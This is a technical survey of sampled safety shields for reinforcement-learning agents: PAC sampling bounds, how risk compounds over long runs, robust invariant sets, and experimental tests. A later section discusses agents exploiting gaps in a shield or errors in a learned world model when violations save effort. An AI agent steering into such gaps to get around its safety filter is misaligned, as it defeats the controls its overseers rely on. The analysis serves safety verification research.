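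For some continuous systems, sure and almost-sure safety are equivalent. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) studies systems subject to a random disturbance at every step. Suppose some disturbance can push such a system out of a closed set, meaning one that contains its own boundary. If the next state depends continuously on the disturbance, then all sufficiently similar disturbances also push the system out, and together they have positive probability. So if the system almost surely never leaves a closed set, no permitted disturbance can make it leave, and the set is called a robust invariant set. This argument fails for the icy point because the cart's motion jumps there, and such jumps are common in hybrid systems.

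### What no sampling method can guarantee

Two papers from 2021 show that no method of choosing samples is guaranteed to find the rare transitions that matter with a number of samples fixed in advance. Both consider an unknown Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, where the learner can explore the transition probabilities only by simulation.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that, for safety specifications, no learning algorithm can guarantee a limit N on the number of poor policies it outputs if N must not depend on the transition probabilities. The algorithm outputs a new policy after every simulated step. A policy is poor if its probability of staying safe over the whole infinite run is below the best possible by more than a chosen tolerance, which is not the missed measure ε. The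 limit must hold with a chosen confidence, and N may depend on the numbers of states and actions, the length of the specification, the tolerance and the confidence.

The counterexample has two safe states, here called the left and right rooms, and one unsafe state. The agent starts in the left room, where it can stay or move to the right room, from which it cannot return. In one of the rooms, each step leads to the unsafe state with a small probability p.

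- If the right room leaks, the only perfectly safe policy is to stay in the left room for ever.
- If the left room leaks, the perfectly safe policy is to move at once.

For any tolerance below one half, every policy's failure probability exceeds the tolerance in at least one of the two cases. Let x be the probability that a policy never moves as long as no leak occurs. If the right room leaks, an agent that moves there will eventually fail, so the policy stays safe with probability x. If the left room leaks, an agent that never moves will fail, so the policy stays safe with probability at most 1−x. These two probabilities cannot both exceed one half.

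Suppose that an algorithm keeps the promise with 90 per cent confidence for N = 1 million. Alur and colleagues choose p small enough that, with probability at least 0.9, the simulator shows no leak during the algorithm's first 2N+1 steps. Here p = 0.00000005 is small enough. Then, whichever room leaks, there is a probability of at least 0.8 that the algorithm keeps the promise and the simulator shows no leak during these steps.

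When the leak is not visible, the algorithm receives the same data as it would from a process with no leak. On that leak-free process, it would therefore have a probability of at least 0.8 of producing at most N policies that are bad for a leak on the right, and a probability of at least 0.8 of producing at most N that are bad for a leak on the left. But each of the 2N+1 policies is bad in at least one of these cases, so the two events cannot both occur, and their probabilities cannot add up to 1.6.

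This argument depends on the infinite horizon. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that small changes in transition probabilities have small effects on finite-horizon objectives. A room that leaks with probability 0.00000005 per step is safe for 1,000 steps with probability above 0.9999, so a learner that overlooks the leak loses almost nothing. Over an infinite run, the same oversight lowers the probability of staying safe from one to zero.

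Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an objective written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", is efficiently PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. An objective is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H steps of any run decide whether the run satisfies it. For example, "safe for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "always safe" is not. "Efficiently" means that the number of samples grows at most polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, 1/δ and the inverse of the tolerance.

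Alur and colleagues use one example to prove that no algorithm works for the whole class of safety specifications. Yang and colleagues construct a pair of processes for every property that isn't finitary, so each of these properties is unlearnable on its own. Their theorem also covers learners that can start a simulation from any state with any action, as engineers do when they build a sampled abstraction.

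The pairs work much like the two rooms, and the learner has to see a transition of probability p to tell the processes apart. For this it needs at least

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1−p)

samples. With δ = 0.01 and p = 0.000001, that is about 3.9 million. The bound grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no formula that leaves out p can give a sufficient number. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on such processes. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed more and more samples to find near-optimal policies reliably.

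Fixing the policy in advance doesn't remove the difficulty. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) study whether a given policy reaches a target with probability one in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*. They prove that a learner with only samples can't produce or check a certificate of this within a budget that depends only on the size of the process and the confidence. To confirm that the policy reaches the target, the learner has to see a rare transition. When the claim is that the policy is safe, seeing the rare transition refutes it, but a learner that hasn't seen one still can't confirm the claim.

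A method for building shields could avoid false claims by declaring hardly any cell safe, and the theorems about near-optimal policies do not rule this out. But a variant of the same argument shows how little such a method could achieve. Suppose that it draws N samples and, whatever the process, falsely declares a given cell almost surely safe with probability at most δ. Let c be the probability that it declares the cell safe when the cell really is. Now change the process so that every step leads to an unsafe state with probability p and otherwise works as before. With probability (1−p)^N the samples show no such step, and the method then behaves as it did on the original process. It therefore declares the cell safe with probability at least (1−p)^N · c. This declaration is now false, so

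(1−p)^N · c ≤ δ.

Since p can be arbitrarily small, c can be at most δ. For example, a method that makes false claims in at most 1 per cent of cases on every possible process will recognise a perfectly safe cell at most 1 per cent of the time, however large N is.

These results do not rule out an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy as the number of samples goes to infinity. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) aims for this when the task is to reach a target, but convergence alone does not tell the user when to stop sampling. The results also assume that the learner knows nothing about the transition probabilities. A known lower bound on the positive ones would keep p from shrinking to zero. Finally, the results apply only to methods that treat the simulator as a black box, which excludes the JuliaReach computation for the bouncing ball because it used the equations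 of motion.

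## How does the risk grow with running time?

A shielded agent can take tens of thousands of steps an hour, so a small risk per step can become a large risk per run. The hazard hₖ is the probability of a violation at step k, given that the run has been safe so far. We assume for now that the hazard never exceeds ε, the missed measure in the sampling certificate. This assumption is optimistic, because the agent may spend its time in states where missed successors are more common than in the samples.

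### From one step to many

A run stays safe for T steps if it gets through each of them in turn. It gets through the first with probability 1−h₁, then through the second with probability 1−h₂, and so on. Therefore

P(safe for T steps) = (1−h₁) · (1−h₂) · … · (1−h_T).

The steps need not be independent, because each hazard already takes the earlier steps into account. Every factor is at least 1−ε, which gives

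P(violation within T steps) ≤ 1 − (1−ε)^T ≤ Tε.

The simpler bound Tε is the union bound over the steps. It is nearly as good as the first bound while Tε is small, but is useless once Tε reaches 1. The same reasoning applies to blocks of steps. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the risk over the next n steps and adds these bounds over consecutive blocks, so the total grows at most linearly with time.

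The table shows the first bound for an agent that acts every 0.1 seconds, as in the bouncing-ball model of Brorholt and colleagues, where an episode lasts 120 seconds.

| Running time | Steps | ε = 10⁻² | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 120 seconds | 1,200 | over 99.99% | 11% | 0.12% |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | over 99.99% | 97% | 3.5% |
| 1 day | 864,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 58% |
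| 1 year | 315 million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With ε = 10⁻⁴, the bound passes 50 per cent after 6,931 steps, which take less than twelve minutes.

To find the ε that a given running time needs, one solves the formula for ε. If the total risk over T steps may be at most r, then

ε = 1 − (1−r)^(1/T), or about r/T for small r.

A year of operation at a total risk of 1 per cent requires ε ≈ 3 · 10⁻¹¹. The example with 1.8 million cell-action pairs would then need about 600 billion samples per pair, by the simplest formula with one successor per pair and 99 per cent confidence for the whole grid. Brorholt and colleagues used 16 samples per pair on a grid of this size, and their computation took just over two minutes. If computation time grew in proportion to the number of samples, the larger computation would take about 160,000 years.

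### Why the confidence enters only once

The confidence 1−δ does not decay in this way, because the engineers draw the samples only once. If the draw was good, the bound ε holds for the model throughout the run. Counting both the draw and the run,

P(violation within T steps) ≤ δ + 1 − (1−ε)^T.

A single fresh step leads to a missed successor with probability at most δ + ε. Over a whole run, δ counts only once because all the steps share the same draw. For δ = 0.01, ε = 10⁻⁶ and 1,200 steps, the probability of reaching a missed successor is therefore at most about 1.1 per cent. Treating every step as a fresh one would wrongly put the bound above 99.99 per cent.

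*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, by Wu, Ong and Xue, gives a guarantee of the same form. With confidence 1−δ, the probability that a run reaches a target set within K steps and stays safe until then is at least (1−ε)^K. The number of samples depends on ε and δ but not on K.

If engineers rebuild the shield from new samples, each new draw adds its own δ. If they rebuild it every day for a year, there are 365 chances of a bad draw, so each draw needs a correspondingly smaller δ to keep the total risk the same. Reducing δ this much takes few extra samples.

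### An upper bound is not a prediction

The figure of 97 per cent for an hour at ε = 10⁻⁴ is the largest risk compatible with the certificate, and the real risk may be zero. A shield that misses only harmless successors can have the same certificate as one with a hazard of exactly 10⁻⁴ at every step. An agent using the first shield never breaks the safety rule, while an agent using the second fails within an hour in 97 per cent of runs.

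Even where some hazard exists, ε may be far above it. In the artificial example of Peper and colleagues, the certified bound was 0.01, while the best estimate of the missing mass was 0.0009. Over 100 steps, a constant hazard of 0.01 gives a 63 per cent risk, compared with 9 per cent for a hazard of 0.0009. Most of the missing transitions might also be harmless, which would lower the risk further.

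Predicting failures requires a lower bound on the hazard. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that overlook a safety instruction from much earlier in a conversation. They show that if the hazard is at least ε at each of n opportunities for a violation, a violation occurs with probability at least 1 − (1−ε)^n. This is the same expression as before, but here it is a lower bound on the risk.

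Their n counts only the occasions on which a violation is possible, not every turn of the conversation. Many of a shielded agent's steps may likewise carry no hazard. An agent that passes a dangerous cell once an hour accumulates risk far more slowly than one that passes it every second.

### When is failure certain in the long run?

Over an unlimited run, the probability of staying safe is the infinite product of the factors 1−hₖ. If no hazard equals 1, this product is zero exactly when the hazards add up to infinity.

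Shen and colleagues prove that an infinite sum makes failure certain. Since 1−x is at most e^(−x), the probability of staying safe for n steps is at most

e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)),

which tends to zero if the sum in the exponent grows without limit. Their version allows the hazard to depend on the whole history of the run, as long as it stays above fixed lower bounds that add up to infinity.

Conversely, suppose the sum is finite. Then from some step K onwards, the hazards add up to less than one half, so a run that is still safe at that point has a better than even chance of staying safe forever. The run reaches step K safely with positive probability, because that probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers.

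The hazard may fall to zero and still make failure certain. If hₖ = 1/(k+1), the probability of staying safe for n steps is

(1/2) · (2/3) · … · (n/(n+1)) = 1/(n+1).

Shen and colleagues give hₖ = 1/2ᵏ as an example of the opposite case. These hazards add up to 1, and the product converges to about 0.29.

| Hazard at step k | Sum of all hazards | Safe for 1,000 steps | Safe for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
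| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1/2ᵏ | 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 1/(k+1) | infinite | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | infinite | 90% | 0% |
| 0.0001/k | infinite | 99.93% | 0% |

Only the first process in the table is almost surely safe, because a single positive hazard rules out almost-sure safety. An infinite sum of hazards may matter little in practice. The process in the last row eventually fails with probability one, but its probability of having failed reaches one half only after about 10³⁰¹⁰ steps.

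### When can hazards shrink?

The hazard can fall even if the shield does not improve, because a growing share of the surviving runs are in safe regions. Suppose that half of all runs settle in a region without leaks and the other half in a region with a hazard of 0.01 per step. The hazard across all runs is 0.005 at the first step. After 500 steps, nearly all runs in the leaky region have failed, and the hazard among the survivors is below 0.0001. The probability that a run stays safe for ever is still one half. Shen and colleagues note that the hazard is zero once a run enters a verified region that it cannot leave.

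The random movements may also shrink over time. Tkachev and Abate analyse a process that multiplies a number x by a random factor at each step. In the simplest case the factor is σξ, where σ is fixed and ξ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. The process is safe while x lies between −1 and 1. The random jumps are small when x is close to zero and vanish when x is zero.

Whether a run can stay safe for ever depends on the expected logarithm of the factor's size. When σ is below about 1.89, this is negative, so x tends to zero, and a run that starts close enough to zero has a positive probability of staying safe for ever. For larger σ, every run that does not start at exactly zero eventually leaves the safe interval. If σ is below 1, the expected value of x² shrinks at every step, so a run starting at x stays safe for ever with probability at least 1 − x². For a run starting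 at x = 0.1, that probability is at least 99 per cent.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics*, use such behaviour to reduce an infinite horizon to a finite one. They look for a non-negative function of the state whose expected value decays exponentially, and use it to derive an exponentially decaying bound on the probability of a violation after time T. They then choose T large enough to make this risk negligible, and compute the risk up to T with a finite-horizon method. Their approach requires the equations of motion, including the noise.

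More data can also lower the hazard, but perhaps not fast enough. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023), the learner lists the successors it has seen for each state and action. After N visits, the probability of meeting an unlisted successor is at most c/N, where c depends on the size of the problem and the confidence. An agent that keeps returning to the same state and action has bounds of c, c/2, c/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, though only logarithmically, and reaches about 14c after a million visits. The paper adds them up over episodes of fixed length, where the sum is finite. Over an infinite run, the bounds do not show whether the hazard falls fast enough, since the hazards may be much smaller than the bounds.

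In other systems the hazard cannot shrink. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) describes a system in which even the best control action leaves a risk of at least 30 per cent at every step, so at most 3 per cent of runs survive ten steps. According to *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023), unbounded disturbances drive a system out of any bounded set with probability one over an infinite horizon. This result assumes that the noise does not fade, as it does near zero in Tkachev and Abate's example.

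Control engineers therefore often aim for safety only over a finite horizon. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that safety cannot be guaranteed forever under general unbounded noise, and aims to bound the probability of leaving the safe set within N steps.

### What a positive chance of safety for ever requires

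A small error in the one-step probabilities can determine whether a process appears to have any chance of staying safe for ever. Tkachev and Abate take a process that does have such a chance and add a rare disturbance. At each step, with probability w, the system jumps to a random state, which is unsafe with probability v. This changes no one-step probability by more than w, but the system now has at least a probability wv of becoming unsafe at every step, so the probability of staying safe for ever drops to zero. They add that a model fitted only to measurements can never rule out such a negligible change. Data alone therefore cannot establish that the system has a region it never leaves.

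For a large class of systems, such a region is exactly what a positive chance of staying safe for ever requires. Wu, Ong and Xue make three assumptions:

- The next state depends continuously on the current state and on a random disturbance.
- The safe set is compact, which means that it is bounded and contains its own boundary.
- The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution with full support on a compact set, so that every neighbourhood of every permitted disturbance has positive probability.

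Under these assumptions, Wu, Ong and Xue prove that some state has a positive probability of staying safe for ever if and only if the safe set contains a non-empty robust invariant set.

One direction is immediate, because a run that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it. The proof of the other direction looks for the safest states:

1. Let V(x) be the probability that a run from x stays safe for ever. If states with a value of at least v approach a state x, then x also has a value of at least v, because the motion is continuous and the safe set includes its boundary. On a compact set, such a function attains its largest value m, and m is positive by assumption.
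2. V(x) is the average of V over the possible next states, where unsafe states count as zero. If V(x) = m, no next state can have a higher value, so almost all of them must also have the value m.
3. A run that starts among the states with value m therefore almost surely stays among them. These states are all safe, so m = 1.
4. These states form a closed set that the system almost surely never leaves. By continuity and full support, no permitted disturbance can make it leave either.

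If any state has a positive chance, then, some state has a chance of 100 per cent.

A small change in the safe set can make failure certain instead of impossible. Suppose that at each step a position halves and then shifts by a random amount between −1 and 1. If the positions from −2 to 2 are safe, no run that starts there ever leaves, since even in the worst case the position 2 is halved to 1 and then shifted back to 2. If only the positions from −1.9 to 1.9 are safe, there is no robust invariant set, because its largest position s would have to satisfy s/2 + 1 ≤ s, which requires s ≥ 2. Every run then eventually leaves, because six shifts close enough to 1 are sufficient from any safe position. Making large shifts less likely would delay the failure, but preventing it would require ruling them out.

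### Finite processes, and where continuity fails

The equivalence is easier to see in a finite Markov chain, a process with finitely many states in which the next state depends only on the current one. Starting from some state, the chain has a positive chance of staying safe forever exactly when the safe states contain a non-empty set that the chain cannot leave once inside.

Suppose that every nonempty set of safe states has a transition leading out of it. Each safe state then has a path to an unsafe state, and the shortest such path has at most as many steps as there are safe states. Let m be the length of the longest of these shortest paths, and let p be the smallest positive transition probability. From any safe state, the process reaches an unsafe state within m steps with probability at least p^m. The probability that it stays safe for j blocks of m steps is therefore at most (1 − p^m)^j,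 which tends to zero as j grows. With five safe states and p = 0.1, the probability of staying safe for a million steps is at most 14 per cent. For a known chain, an algorithm can search the transition graph for the largest set of safe states that no transition leaves, as Tkachev and Abate explain.

Shielded hybrid systems usually violate the continuity assumption. The system in the theorem has no free choices, so its equation of motion has to include the agent and the shield. A shield treats all states in a cell alike but may allow different actions in the next cell, so two almost identical states on either side of a border can lead to different actions. The physics may also be discontinuous. Two balls can start a control period in almost the same state and end it with opposite velocities, because one has just bounced and the other is about to.

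A robust invariant set, which the process never leaves once inside, still guarantees safety in such systems, but its absence no longer implies eventual failure. Tkachev and Abate show this by changing their process at a single point. It now jumps from exactly zero to 2, which is outside the safe interval, so the interval no longer contains a robust invariant set. But a run that starts close to zero, though not at it, almost surely never hits that point, and if σ is below 1.89, it still has a positive chance of staying safe for ever.

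### What can "99.99 per cent safe" mean?

The phrase can mean very different things if no time horizon is given. In the table, each unit of time is safe with probability at least 99.99 per cent, given that the run was safe until then.

| Unit to which the 99.99 per cent applies | Largest possible risk in an hour | Largest possible risk in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A step of 0.1 seconds | 97% | over 99.99% |
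| An episode of 120 seconds | 0.3% | over 99.99% |
| An hour | 0.01% | 58% |
| The whole unlimited run | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A sampling certificate with ε = 10⁻⁴ supports at most the first row, and only if the hazard really stays below ε. If 99.99 per cent is instead the confidence 1−δ, it implies no limit on the risk without a stated ε. The last row instead requires the total hazard over an infinite run to stay close to 0.0001. In the systems of Wu, Ong and Xue, this is impossible without a robust invariant set.

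Brorholt and colleagues report safety per simulated episode, with a probability of at least 99.9999 per cent for the bouncing ball. A risk of one in a million per 120-second episode would grow to 23 per cent over a year of consecutive episodes.

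## Why can the agent meet missed successors more often than ε suggests?

The bounds in the previous section assume that the hazard never exceeds ε. But the certificate measures ε under the sampling distribution, which usually spreads states evenly over a cell or over the whole state space. In a running system, the dynamics and the agent's choices determine which states are reached, and they may lead to the states where the model misses successors most often.

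Brorholt and colleagues measured how complete their bouncing-ball model was on 100 million states, drawn uniformly from heights up to 15 metres and speeds up to 15 metres per second. They simulated one step from each state under a random action and checked whether the model listed the outcome. On all but the coarsest grids, three points per dimension were enough to list more than 99 per cent of the outcomes. The states of an actual run are distributed quite differently, because the ball starts at rest between 7 and 10 metres and its states during each flight lie on a single curve of constant energy. The agent may therefore meet missed successors far more often than once in a hundred steps if they are common along such curves, or never if the curves contain none.

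### Rare in the samples, certain in the run

A one-step certificate does not cover the second step of a run, even if the first state is uniformly random. Two examples from Coppola and colleagues show how much this can matter.

In the first example, a grid, every run from the bottom left cell enters a small patch of a second cell. The next step from this patch leads to an unsafe cell, while the next step from the rest of the second cell leads to a safe one. Every run from the bottom left cell therefore becomes unsafe. Uniform sampling from the second cell gives a lower estimate of the risk because many samples fall outside the patch.

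Suppose the patch takes up 1 per cent of its cell. Multiplying the one-step probabilities then gives a risk of 1 per cent, although the true risk is 100 per cent. With probability 0.37, 100 random samples all miss the patch. The shield's model then lists only the safe successor, and the game solver puts both cells in the winning region. A certificate with ε = 0.01 would be correct for this model.

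The second example is the system on the numbers from 0 to 1 that appeared earlier, where one successor had measure zero. Its state x changes according to a threshold λ, which is positive and less than 1/16:

- If x is greater than λ, the next state is x/2.
- If x is at most λ, the next state is x/2 + 1/2.

A uniformly random state jumps up with probability λ, which can be as small as one likes. But repeated halving brings every run down to λ eventually, so every run jumps within 1 + log₂(1/λ) steps, rounded up. For λ = 0.01, this is eight steps, and a run from 0.8 needs all of them:

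0.8 → 0.4 → 0.2 → 0.1 → 0.05 → 0.025 → 0.0125 → 0.00625 → 0.503125

After that, the run jumps once every seven steps, about 14 times as often as a uniformly random state would. If λ were one millionth, the jump would appear in the samples 10,000 times less often, but every run would still jump within 21 steps.

Suppose the model lacks the jump, and a run that has come down to λ commits a violation if it then lands above one half. With ε = 0.01, the formula 1 − (1−ε)^T would give a risk of at most 7.7 per cent over eight steps, but every run fails. Every eight-step sample would have contained the jump, which is why Coppola and colleagues sample whole runs.

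### From ε to κε

The bound can be repaired if one knows how unevenly the runs visit the states. For a given action, let m(x) be the probability that a step from state x leads to a missed successor. Let u(x) be the density of the sampling distribution, and v(x) the density of the current state among runs that have not yet met a missed successor. If v(x) is at most κ times u(x) for every x, then

∫ m(x) v(x) dx ≤ κ · ∫ m(x) u(x) dx ≤ κε.

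The left-hand side is the probability that the current step leads to a missed successor. A run cannot break the safety rule until it reaches a missed successor, so κε replaces ε in the bound for T steps, provided that κ is large enough for every step.

κ is 1 if the runs visit the states exactly as the sampling did, and 100 if they are spread evenly over a hundredth of the state space. With ε = 10⁻⁴, increasing κ from 1 to 100 would raise the bound for 1,200 steps from 11 per cent to over 99.99 per cent.

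We can calculate κ exactly for the system with λ = 0.01. The table covers runs from a uniformly random start until their first jump.

| Step | Position of runs that have not jumped | κ | κε | Actual probability of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.005 to 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.005 to 0.25 | 4.1 | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.005 to 0.125 | 8.3 | 8.3% | 4.2% |
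| 5 | 0.005 to 0.0625 | 17 | 17% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 0.005 to 0.0313 | 38 | 38% | 19% |
| 7 | 0.005 to 0.0156 | 94 | 94% | 47% |
| 8 | 0.005 to 0.0078 | 356 | no limit | 100% |

κ at least doubles at each step, because halving confines the runs to half the space. From step 2 to step 7, the bound is twice the actual probability, because runs that have not jumped never get below 0.005 and so reach only the upper half of the interval from which the system jumps.

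Any contracting system, which brings states closer together at every step, has a similar effect. If each step multiplies all distances by at most l < 1, it multiplies volumes in n dimensions by at most lⁿ. After k steps, runs that start uniformly distributed over a region fill at most l^(nk) of its volume, so κ is at least 1/l^(nk). If a system in two dimensions halves all distances at each step, κ exceeds a million after ten steps. Many controllers are designed to make a system contract so that it reaches a set value and stays there.

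In 2024, Coppola and colleagues derived a limit on how quickly a certificate can weaken in this way. The limit requires a known lower bound on how far one step can shrink distances. In one of their examples, a linear system with two dimensions and three actions, extending the guarantee from four steps to five multiplied its error bound by 11.4, from 0.012 to 0.14. Each step of this system shrinks areas to about 29 per cent of their size, so the set of states that lead into a gap under a given action can be about 3.5 times as large as the gap. There is one such set for each of the three actions.

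If the motion takes many states to a single point, as when the cart stops at the buffer, no finite κ exists. Random disturbances limit κ. If every step adds a random error that is uniform over a hundredth of the state space, even an agent that steers deliberately cannot raise κ much above 100.

The agent's choice of action may add another factor. A certificate can bound the missed measure by ε for each action separately, but an agent that sees the exact state can pick an action with a missed successor whenever there is one. With k actions, the bound becomes kκε. For whole action sequences, Coppola and colleagues note that the corresponding factor is exact when each dangerous starting state has only one sequence that leads to unseen behaviour.

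### When nothing is random

If a deterministic system always starts in the same state and the agent's policy is also deterministic, every run is the same, so either all runs hit a gap or none do.

A small change in the cart's starting position can decide whether it stays safe. Suppose the agent moves right whenever the sampled shield permits it. A cart that starts at the buffer, at 0, reaches 2.4 after three moves, just short of the ice, and the shield then makes it go back. Whatever the agent does, this cart can stop only at 0, 0.8, 1.6 or 2.4, so it always stays safe. A cart that starts at 0.1 reaches 2.5 after the same three moves, which is on the ice. Two steps later it is at 4.2, past the edge of the safe track.

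In both cases, the ice covers a tenth of cell C and the certificate is the same. The formula 1 − (1−ε)^T gives the wrong probability of a violation for both runs. The true probability is zero in the first and one in the second. Repeating the run does not average out the risk either, because if a thousand identical carts start at 0.1 with this agent, all of them fail in the fifth step.

### Where the reward leads

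A trained agent goes where its reward is high, which may be close to the edge of the winning region or far from it. This matters because missed successors deep inside the region are usually harmless. In two tasks of Brorholt and colleagues, the reward is higher near the edge: a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing, and an oil pump has to keep the volume of oil low but above a minimum. Their voltage converter has to stay close to 15 volts and may deviate by half a volt in either direction, so its reward is highest in the middle of the safe range.

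One of their experiments with the car suggests that minimising cost can increase contact with the edge. The team compared ways of choosing among the safe actions when the shield overruled the agent and left several available. The shield intervened 13.5 times on average when the choice was random and 17.4 times when it minimised cost. Choosing to minimise interventions lowered the average to 11.4 but raised cost by 3.7 per cent. The shield intervenes only in states where it forbids some action, so more interventions suggest more time near the edge.

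Training can also teach an agent to avoid situations where its shield would intervene. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots together with a safety filter, which corrects actions much as a post-shield does. The robots learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. By contrast, according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), earlier studies found that a policy unaware of its filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions.

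Agents may also come to rely on the shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained with a shield were less safe without it than an agent trained unshielded, even when they were penalized 100 points for each blocked action. With the shield on, all the agents performed similarly. But if the shield has a gap, an agent that has learned little about avoiding unsafe actions has no other protection.

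*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest experiment on how much the agent matters. It tests a heuristic shield that permits some risk on a drone that has to deliver goods without crashing. The greedy agent ignores safety, the timid one prefers safe choices, and the random one picks every action with equal probability. The table gives the probability of a crash without the shield and with it at two of the tested safety thresholds.

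| Agent | No shield | Threshold 1% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 24% | 0.1% | 24% |
| Random | 96% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Timid | 1.4% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

At the looser threshold, the shield blocked none of the greedy agent's actions, and this agent crashed more than four times as often as the random one. At the stricter threshold, the random agent was by far the most dangerous. So neither agent is a reliable worst case, and tests that use random agents can underestimate the risk. The drone's model was finite and fully known, so these risks came from the shield's rule, not from missed successors.

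Engineers usually build the shield before they train the agent, so they do not know the visiting distribution, which keeps changing during training. Learned safety filters have a similar problem. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes filters that are trained mainly on a cautious policy's actions but later evaluate the actions of a policy performing a task, such as dragging a bag along a table. *FAITH* (2026) keeps earlier unsafe and near-boundary examples in the filter's training data so that the filter still covers these cases as the policy changes.

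### Do trained agents find the gaps?

No published experiment appears to show a trained agent finding and using a gap in a sampled shield. It is unclear whether anyone has trained an agent specifically to look for one.

The concern comes partly from agents that train inside a learned model of their environment. *World Models* (2018) warns that such an agent can easily find a policy that does well in the model but fails in reality, usually because it visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) notes that robot controllers optimised in simulation routinely exploit differences between the simulator and real physics. But agents don't always exploit model errors. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a learned model's predicted returns for a swinging robot arm were close to the actual ones, which suggests that the policy was not exploiting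 errors. This is probably because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

If an agent behind a sampled shield trains in the full simulator, only the shield relies on the incomplete model. The agent experiences the consequences when it reaches a missed successor during training, so it can learn to avoid such successors if violations are penalized, or to seek them out if violations save effort.

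Brorholt and colleagues came close to testing the second case with UPPAAL COSHY. They trained their agent to hit a bouncing ball as rarely as possible, and a ball that has come to rest needs no more hits. Without a shield, the agent never hit the ball, which came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. With a sampled shield, the agent hit the ball about 35 times in 120 seconds, and none of 10,000 runs was unsafe. This puts the probability of a violation at no more than 0.00053 per run, with 99 per cent confidence. Training therefore favoured using a gap in the shield, but the agent apparently did not find one.

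If training leads into a gap only once in a billion steps, the agent will probably never learn what happens there, so it can hardly seek the gap out. It may still end up there later if its reward leads it there for another reason, such as to take a shortcut that a complete shield would have blocked.

A shield built from a complete abstraction is safe for every visiting distribution, because Player 2 in the safety game may pick even the least likely successor. A sampled abstraction gives this protection only against the successors it records. An agent that knew of a harmful gap and could steer precisely enough would reach it every time, even if the gap's measure were only 10⁻¹².

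## What have tests of sampled shields found?

In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues tested their sampled shields in two ways. They compared the finite model with the simulator one step at a time, and they let an agent act behind the finished shield and checked for violations. One of the 21 sampled shields they put through the second test failed.

In the first test, described above, three points per dimension were enough to list more than 99 per cent of the outcomes of 100 million random steps. This held for cells up to 1 wide, and adding points raised the share more than shrinking the cells did.

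The test states are random, unlike the lattice points, so the share of outcomes missing from the model estimates its missed measure. With 100 million draws, the probability that this estimate is more than 0.00015 too low is at most 1 per cent, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. A model that lists 99 per cent of the outcomes therefore has a missed measure of at most about 0.0102, for a uniformly random state and a random action. At that rate, the compounding formula allows a violation in practically every 120-second episode, so we can conclude little about the shield from this test alone.

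For the second test, the team used an agent that picks its actions at random, with a post-shield to correct it. They reasoned that a trained agent may have learned to act safely most of the time, so the shield would need to correct it less often. They tested each shield over a million episodes.

### The bouncing ball

| Cell width | How the successors were found | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
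| 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 points | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.02 | 8 points | 4 min 2 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.02 | 16 points | 11 min 3 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 2 points | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 4 points | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 8 points | 27 min 21 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 16 points | 56 min 32 s | no unsafe run |
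| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | start state not winning |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

The shield that failed came from the coarser grid, with four simulated states per cell. Using sixteen states per cell either eliminated the failures or made them too rare to show up in a million episodes.

The 41-hour JuliaReach computation also provides a check that needs no test runs. The exact grid model includes every successor that the sampled model recorded, and JuliaReach's list includes every successor in the exact model. The exact shield therefore permits every action that JuliaReach's shield permits, and the sampled shield permits every action that the exact shield permits. Any action that the sampled shield wrongly permits must be in a cell where it differs from JuliaReach's shield. If these two shields permitted the same actions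 throughout JuliaReach's winning region, the sampled shield would be surely safe from every state in that region. Brorholt and colleagues overlaid the two shields and found that they largely agree, with JuliaReach's slightly more restrictive, but did not count the cells where the shields differ.

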